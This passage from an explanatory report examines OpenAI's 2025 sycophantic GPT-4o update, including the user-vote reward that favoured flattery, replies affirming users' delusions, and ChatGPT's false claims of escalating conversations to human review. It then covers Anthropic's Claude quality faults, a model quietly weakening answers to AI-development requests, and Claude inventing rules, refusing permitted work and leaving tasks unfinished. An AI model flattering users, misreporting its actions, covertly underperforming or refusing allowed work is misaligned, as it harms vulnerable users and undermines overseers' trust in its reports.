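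OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the episode, reports that the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before launch, also "generally looked good". None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although it was against the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, not flattery of users who meant no harm.

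OpenAI has experienced staff chat with each candidate model before launch, a step it calls a "vibe check". It reports that some of them said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy.

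These accounts may be compatible, since a discussion on Slack is not a formal test result. But the difference matters, because a tester with a vague bad feeling is much easier to overrule than one who has named the fault and can point to the rule against it. OpenAI has an interest in the vaguer version, and the Times account relies partly on anonymous sources. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had to choose between its testers' subjective doubts and the good response from test users, and that it launched.

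### Four days

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users disagreed almost immediately. One asked ChatGPT, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects worse examples. In one, a user wrote that he had stopped taking his medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of him for speaking his truth.

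OpenAI monitored early use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This was quick to do and reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

These complaints had fewer technical details than the bug reports described earlier. But one short exchange could show the fault, other users could try the same question within a minute, and hardly anyone defended the answer about the cereal cafe. The complaints also arrived just after an update, so the update was the obvious likely cause, and OpenAI could return to an older version.

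### How a vote became a reward

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes users give ChatGPT's replies. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

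A new signal can have this effect even if nobody touches the old one. OpenAI's account gives no formula, but suppose that the total reward is a weighted average:

R = (1 − w) × P + w × V

Here P is the score from the primary signal, V is the score from votes, and w is the weight on votes. Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. With invented scores, a frank reply gets P = 0.8 and V = 0.5, while a flattering reply gets P = 0.5 and V = 0.9. If votes have no weight, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.5. If w is 0.5, the frank reply gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours flattery. This happens whenever w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The primary signal still scores the frank reply 0.3 higher, but that advantage has less weight in the combined score.

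Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' votes and used its predictions as the reward. He thinks this reward was probably too easy to over-optimise, because reinforcement learning with several rewards improves whichever one is easiest to raise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also rates the response. Users who vote on a chat reply have nearly always written the prompt themselves.

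Besides the votes, OpenAI suspected the update's changes to how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. Stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that they did so in general. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

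Some of Lambert's acquaintances in the field believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees. He had spoken to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and says they do not think about raising user retention at all. The Times, however, reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. Both accounts could be right. The people who trained HH may have made an honest mistake, and the people who approved it may have been too pleased that users kept coming back.

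### How approval can rise while a rare harm grows fivefold

An example with invented numbers shows why OpenAI could not have learned about the most serious cases from the votes. Suppose that users vote on 100,000 replies from each of the old and new versions, and that 100 of the replies in each set go to people who are developing a delusion.

Ordinary users like the warmer tone, so their approval rises from 80% to 83%. The old version affirms the delusion in 10 of the 100 replies to people who have one, and the new version does so in 50. These users vote up 90% of the replies that affirm their belief and 30% of the replies that question it. With the old version, their upvotes are

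0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 36

and with the new version

0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 60

| Invented figures, per 100,000 votes | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes from ordinary users | 79,920 | 82,917 |
| Upvotes from users with a delusion | 36 | 60 |
| Overall approval | 79.96% | 82.98% |
| Replies that affirm a delusion | 10 | 50 |

Overall approval rises by three percentage points while the harmful replies become five times as common, partly because those replies are still rare. If the users with delusions had voted down every reply that affirmed their belief, overall approval of the new version would still have been 82.93%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

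But if they had voted that way, an analyst who looked at this group separately would have found the problem. In the example, the group's approval rises from 36% to 60%, so analysing it separately makes the new version seem even better for the people it harms. Worse, if the company uses the votes as a reward, training will push the model towards affirming delusions, because those replies get three times as many upvotes as the alternative.

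People in this state plausibly do approve of such replies. The emails that reached Altman in March were enthusiastic. A member of a support group for people who have been through these episodes told Michigan Public (2026) that when he thought he was talking to a digital god, "I got dopamine from every prompt". Improving the layout of the feedback form would not have helped much while he felt that way.

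Reading replies at random could not reliably have replaced the votes. Someone who read 1,000 replies from the new version would have about a 61% chance of finding no harmful ones, since 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Simulating a user with a delusion 100 times and having someone else judge the replies would reveal about 10 failures in the old version and 50 in the new. A company must already suspect the problem to build that test, and the emails had given OpenAI a reason to in March.

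### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored the version of GPT-4o that it had released in late March, which staff called GG. This removed the most obvious flattery, but Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

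Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario with no history of mental illness, began his decline after the rollback. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start to 6 May 2025. Over about three weeks and more than a million words, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula and that the world's infrastructure was in imminent danger. He stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

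According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI could not see how common such conversations were because it was not searching for them. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Altman's lieutenants had the March emails, but the Times account describes no systematic search prompted by them that spring. Some information also came from employees. After Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave a talk in June about protecting vulnerable users, they approached him at lunch or on Slack, and some described difficult experiences their relatives and friends had had.

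### What Brooks got from customer support

Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports the findings of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole of Brooks's conversation. Brooks had written to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm in detail and including excerpts from the conversation. This was much better evidence than most people could supply. The replies were largely generic or misdirected. Support staff offered advice on personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team.

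Brooks had also tried to report the problem to ChatGPT. Once he realised it had been feeding his delusions, it told him it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review, and later that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". None of this was true, but ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether the chatbot had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed it had not.

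One of the FTC complaints Gizmodo obtained describes the same fault occurring a month earlier. A Pennsylvania user with dangerously high blood pressure wrote that, between 3 and 5 April, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have escalated a problem to human support and to be contacting staff every hour, which left the user waiting for help that was not coming. Gizmodo could not verify the complaint, but the transcript Adler studied shows that ChatGPT could make such false claims.

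Unlike most of what Brooks suffered, this fault would fit in a bug report, because the expected result is clear. ChatGPT should not claim to have contacted staff if it has no means of doing so. The fault resembles the one in the Codex report, where an agent described using tools it didn't have. The consequence is worse in ChatGPT, because a user who believes she has already reported the harm has little reason to look for a real channel.

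Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers, automatic tools for labelling text, that could have detected ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks. He told Nolan that they were not connected to the rest of the safety process. CP24's *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* (2025) suggests the signal would have been strong, reporting that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the conversation showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Someone would still have had to decide what to do about such a conversation, but that is easier than finding it. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

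### Complaints, cases and a wider count

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, according to Gizmodo. Many were about subscriptions people could not cancel, fake ChatGPT sites or bad advice on feeding a puppy, rather than mental health. In one of the others, a Virginia user in their sixties who had come to believe they were an assassination target asked OpenAI to treat the report as a formal harm report instead of feedback. Few people with such an experience would think of writing to the FTC. The agency also removed names and other details before releasing the complaints, so outsiders cannot follow them up.

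Many other users and their families emailed Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who had warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. Monthly visits to his original article rose from about 100 to over 1,300. He places the turning point at the update of 25 April, although press coverage of these cases would also have sent people to him. Users also posted publicly, and a Reddit thread from late April on "Chatgpt induced psychosis" drew more than 1,500 replies, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

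By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These are only the cases reporters could find, so the count is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate. A month earlier, Nolan had cited researchers who counted at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals across all chatbots, only three of which certainly involved ChatGPT.

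In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users show signs of trouble in a given week. The middle column applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
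| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of messages is based on a broader definition than the share of users, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

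OpenAI counted 560,000 people a week who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. Many would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have received a sensible reply, so the gap between that count and the Times's 50 cases does not mean that reporters missed nearly everyone ChatGPT harmed. Still, if ChatGPT seriously harmed only one in a hundred of the 560,000, it harmed 5,600 people in a week, over a hundred times the number the Times found in months.

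False alarms add more uncertainty. OpenAI says it has to accept some of them to detect a useful share of such rare conversations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the tools find four of the five and wrongly flag three other people, the measured rate will be 0.07% instead of the true 0.05%, and nearly half of the flags will be wrong. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its detection, so outsiders cannot correct its figures for these errors.

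The figures were also collected too late to judge what happened in the spring. The Times reports that Heidecke's team analysed a sample of conversations after the August release of GPT-5, a less validating model that replaced GPT-4o as the default. Without a comparable figure for April or May, the estimate cannot show how much harm GPT-4o did or whether GPT-5 reduced it.

### What the lawsuits allege

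Brooks was one of several people who sued OpenAI in November 2025. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), he alleges that OpenAI and Altman intentionally curtailed safety testing and rushed the product to market. He also alleges that they designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic while knowing that it would cause depression and psychosis in some users. According to Fortune (2025), he says he had used ChatGPT as a resource for more than two years before it changed without warning. OpenAI called the situations in the lawsuits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

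OpenAI has admitted that the April update validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and that it launched the update despite testers' misgivings. The transcript supports Brooks's account of what ChatGPT told him. The lawsuits make further claims about what OpenAI knew and whether ChatGPT caused the illness.

The evidence about what OpenAI knew is mixed. OpenAI says that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was referring to worries that went back to 2020, when OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, an app for making chatbot friends. These statements show that people at OpenAI understood the general danger, but not that those who approved the April update expected it to make anyone psychotic, let alone intended it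 to.

Causation is harder to establish. Brooks was well before and recovered after he stopped believing ChatGPT, which makes it plausible that the conversation caused his crisis. Other cases are less clear. Alex Taylor already had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder when he came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Police shot him dead in April 2025. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but unhappy people may also use chatbots more. Østergaard himself treats the link as a hypothesis that urgently needs testing.

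Families of people who died have also sued. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Its earlier safety evaluations had included questions about suicide, but a model that passes such a test in a short exchange can still fail after weeks of conversation.

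### What OpenAI promised, and the evidence since

In its May account, OpenAI committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have blocked HH because of the testers' doubts. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give spot checks more weight, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

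Three months later, Georgetown Law could not tell whether OpenAI had kept these promises. The company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them.

The best evidence so far concerns testing. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* includes a test of how a model responds to signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Clinicians helped OpenAI write descriptions of good and bad responses, so a complaint like the sister's now has something closer to an "expected result". That result is still partly a matter of judgement, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses.

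The new test also exposed many failures that earlier tests had missed. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tended to fail on them, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The company also graded its own model automatically. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired responses.

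Outside researchers have seen progress too. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later simulated a user with delusions. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time. It says this work is limited for now to self-harm and harm to others, so it would probably not have covered Brooks's belief in his formula.

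This is evidence that OpenAI measures more than it did. The promise about qualitative signals was meant for the faults it does not yet measure, and outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI keeps it. If OpenAI abandons a version because testers dislike it, the public may never hear that the version existed. OpenAI mentions no such decision in the October announcement.

But some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company later let customers choose a friendlier personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had done well on that measure in April,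 when users came back to it more often.

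## Complaints that Claude had got worse, 2025 and 2026

Users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, began to complain in August 2025 that it had got worse. They had no newly announced update to connect the problem to, as OpenAI had with the flattery of April 2025. They described different symptoms, and many other users noticed nothing. The model itself had not changed, either then or when a second wave of complaints came in the spring of 2026. Anthropic eventually traced the first wave to three software faults and the second to three product changes.

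### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the first wave of complaints. A postmortem is an engineering team's account of a failure, and this one describes three faults in the systems that run Claude for customers.

The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle texts of up to a million tokens, the words or word fragments a model reads and writes. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to them.

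On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might find an obvious syntax error.

A repair exposed the third fault. A model picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. Claude runs on several chips at once, so those candidates have to be identified across all of them. In December 2024 Anthropic found that this process sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely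 wrong results. The symptoms changed depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were on.

| Fault | Dates | Models | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | None |
| Most probable token dropped | Late August to 4 September (12 September for Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None |

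The routing error affected more people than one would guess from the first row. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a message had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. One developer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model got none.

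Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints, because the reports had become more frequent and did not stop. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, confirmed two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September.

### Why the reports were hard to use

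In early August the complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and many of them may have been. The only known fault at that time affected less than 1% of requests to a single model. The postmortem doesn't explain the complaints made then about Opus, a different Claude model.

By the end of the month the faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and almost none on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. Taken together, the complaints made Claude seem to be getting worse at random.

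Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Averages also hide faults of this kind. Suppose that a request has an 80% chance of a good answer on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate is

0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 60% = 79.84%

which no ordinary evaluation would distinguish from 80%. Even in the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, the rate would fall only to 76.8%. An evaluation that runs on a separate test system would show no drop at all, because the routing error existed only in the live service.

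Anthropic says three kinds of report helped it isolate the faults: descriptions of a specific change, examples of unexpected behaviour, and patterns across different uses. A Thai word in an English answer is a good example of unexpected behaviour, because normal variation rarely produces one.

Staff had more trouble matching reports to deployments. When complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Matching was easier once they understood a fault. After finding the dropped-token bug in Haiku 3.5, they noticed that users were describing problems with Opus 3 consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change there too. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change on that model as a precaution.

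### What engineers may read

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can view conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. Reports sent with the thumbs-down button or Claude Code's bug-reporting command made faults easier to investigate than complaints posted on Reddit without an example, which gave engineers almost nothing to examine.

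The rule justifies some delay in finding errors, because people tell Claude about their health and programmers show it their employers' code. Engineers reading conversations at random to find the routing error sooner would have had to open well over a hundred for each misrouted one.

Developers also do not always need to read conversations to investigate a complaint. Server logs can show where each request went, so a team could compare the rate of thumbs-down votes between groups of servers. Software can look for Thai characters in replies to English questions, and Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The trade-off between privacy and diagnosis is harder when an answer is fluent but less intelligent than it would have been a month earlier. Someone probably has to read that conversation, and it makes sense to ask the user who complained for permission.

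### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The second wave of complaints was about Claude Code. Users wrote that it had become slow, forgetful or lazy, and one quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* said it "feels like a downgrade". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

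On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much Claude reasons from high to medium, because at the high setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had found that the medium setting made Claude slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter, and Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision. Nothing had malfunctioned, but Anthropic learned from the complaints that users would have made a different trade-off.

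The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, which gives it a record of why it made each edit. To save users money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions.

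The same bug stopped the program from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. A support team that sorted complaints by topic would have put the complaints about usage limits under billing and those about forgetfulness under quality.

Human reviewers, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The team took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

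The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between Claude's actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a wider set of evaluations while removing the standing instructions line by line, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

### Seven weeks without a full explanation

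Anthropic began investigating in early March but did not publish its full account until 50 days after the first change. In the meantime, its staff confirmed some of what users said and disputed the rest.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. According to VentureBeat, on 2 April she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claw Times, relaying a report in The Register, gives two of her measures. The number of times Claude read code before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to two. A check for Claude giving up early or avoiding responsibility had never gone off before 8 March, but went off about ten times a day afterwards.

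Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this update changed only the display. He pointed instead to the lower reasoning default and to a 9 February change in how the model decides how much to think. If he is right, Laurenzo found a real decline but misidentified its cause. Her date of 8 March fits the lower default, which was introduced four days earlier. But she also saw reasoning become shallower from February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's April account.

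On 11 April another employee, Thariq Shihipar, denied that Anthropic degraded its models to cope with demand, and said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug the day before. His statement may have been accurate, since the strongest claims were about deliberate degradation, but it did little to help users who had found Claude forgetful for two weeks. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reported on 16 April that Anthropic acknowledged changing the default but denied that the change had anything to do with a shortage of computing power.

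*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users told Anthropic they felt "gaslit". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident as well as a postmortem. Anthropic could have given that signal without knowing every cause. A notice in March that it was investigating reports of lower quality would have let users know to check Claude's work more carefully.

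### Whether the remedies of 2025 had helped

After the first wave of complaints, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy. In 2026 it could immediately rule out the systems that run the model, where all three earlier faults had been, and this is the clearest sign of progress. Continuous evaluations may have made this possible, although Anthropic does not say so.

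But this time the faults were in a part of the product that those remedies covered poorly. Anthropic again reports that complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation and that its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. It again depended on users to find what its tests had missed, and it again credits those who sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

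The new promises fit the new faults more closely. More staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, which should reveal bugs that internal experiments hide. Every change to Claude Code's standing instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, which also helps with diagnosis. If only a tenth of users have a change and most new complaints come from them, the change is probably the cause.

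### Hidden limits and claims of sabotage

Anthropic stated in both postmortems that it does not deliberately make Claude worse. In June 2026, however, its new model Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing large AI models, without telling the user, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and dropped the practice within days. The episode does not contradict the postmortems, because it came after them and was meant to limit what the model could do for AI development, not to save computing power. But it does make later denials less convincing, particularly to AI researchers.

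In November several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* describes a complaint from Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who believed Claude was undermining his AI research. Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to do so. He blamed excessive caution, saying that during long sessions Claude sometimes invents rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do.

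Anthropic's tests support the complaint about unfinished work, but not the accusation of sabotage. The Russian-language article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives results for Mythos 5.2, a model built on the same base as Fable 5.2. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. On medium and hard programming tasks, it left feasible work undone in 6% to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1.

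Some of the people who complained had asked Claude for an explanation, and it had said it made mistakes. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, told people not to rely on such admissions, because a model under pressure will readily say it was wrong even when its decision was sound. The admissions may be just another instance of sycophancy.

Arbus asked people with unfinished tasks to send Anthropic the session ID, which a command in Claude Code displays. This is a reasonable answer to the privacy problem of 2025, because users choose which session to report and engineers know which one to examine.

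### Declines that did not happen

Users also report declines when the product has not changed. In 2023 many said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become "dumber", and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. OpenAI's denial is weak evidence, but there are good reasons to expect false reports. People notice more faults once the novelty has worn off, and they give an assistant harder work as they come to trust it. Someone who has just read many complaints is also more likely to take the next mistake as a sign of decline.

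Chance alone produces many convincing bad days. Suppose that an assistant fails at 20% of tasks and that a developer gives it ten a day. The probability that at least half of them fail is

P(X ≥ 5) ≈ 3.3%

Among 100,000 such developers, about 3,300 will have a day like that today, even though nothing has changed. If one in a hundred of them posts about it, 33 people will say on the same day that the assistant has suddenly got worse.

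*I used to love Claude* (Android Authority, 2026) describes Claude refusing to help with a story about aliens who cast doubt on religious history, and treats the refusal as a sign that newer models were getting worse. When the writer repeated the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude agreed. The refusal was still annoying, and a rising refusal rate would be a real decline, but two attempts with opposite results cannot show that the rate rose.

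Benchmark scores can also mislead. On 12 April 2026, the operators of the BridgeBench test announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had lost 15 percentage points and fallen from second place to tenth, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. VentureBeat reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single result.

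### Telling a fault from a false alarm

A dated list of changes is the best place to start. Anthropic publishes one for Claude Code, and readers can work out from its April account which of the three changes were active when somebody complained.

| Date of the bad session (2026) | Changes active |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower reasoning default |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower reasoning default, repeated loss of reasoning |
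| 7 to 9 April | Repeated loss of reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limits |

A complaint about forgetfulness on 30 March fits the table, but one about a session on 13 April falls in a gap. The second user might not have installed the latest version, might have hit a fault nobody has found, or might have had a bad day. BridgeBench's announcement falls in the same gap, which is another reason to doubt that it detected any of these changes. The list has to include routine server changes as well as new features, because a list of new features alone would not have helped on 29 August 2025.

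Grouping complaints by platform gives the team a baseline. In August 2025, the routing error affected almost no customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service, so they show roughly how much people complain when nothing is wrong. If complaints rise only among Anthropic's direct customers, the cause is probably in Anthropic's own service. If they rise on every platform at once, the cause could be a viral post or a fault in the model.

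Users can sometimes confirm for themselves that an update caused a fault. *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a coding tool that had begun to cut off long answers. The programmer who wrote it went back to the previous version, and the fault disappeared. It returned when he updated again and disappeared when he went back a second time. He used the same model and prompts throughout, so the new version almost certainly caused the fault. This test works for software on the user's own computer, but nobody outside Anthropic could have undone the server faults of 2025 that way.

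A team can run the same prompts every day and watch for changes in the results. Anthropic's first postmortem prompted an independent group, MarginLab, to do this with Claude Code on a fixed set of programming tasks, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, according to qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*.

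A month is a long time to wait, but small samples leave little choice. Suppose that a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and Claude solves about half. Treating the tasks as independent, the 95% margin of error for one day is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 14 percentage points

A three-point drop between two periods exceeds the margin of error only if each period has about 2,100 runs. That takes six weeks per period at this pace, but the word limits of April 2026 lasted four days. Comparing results task by task somewhat reduces the number of runs needed, and a company can do many more runs than a volunteer.

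The reasoning bug, however, appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so more runs would not have revealed it if every test ran without a break. A user who wrote that Claude forgot the morning's decisions whenever she came back from lunch would have given the team the missing condition, and an engineer could have added a pause to the test.

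## Designing the feedback form inside a product: the eBay study

Anthropic found complaints sent from inside Claude easier to investigate than public posts, and Google asks people to report jailbreaks and alignment problems through the feedback function in its products. The design of the feedback form therefore affects what developers learn about such failures. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the forms in popular products and designed a better one. Two of the researchers work at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, and the other two work at eBay, which uses generative AI to write item descriptions and help people shop.

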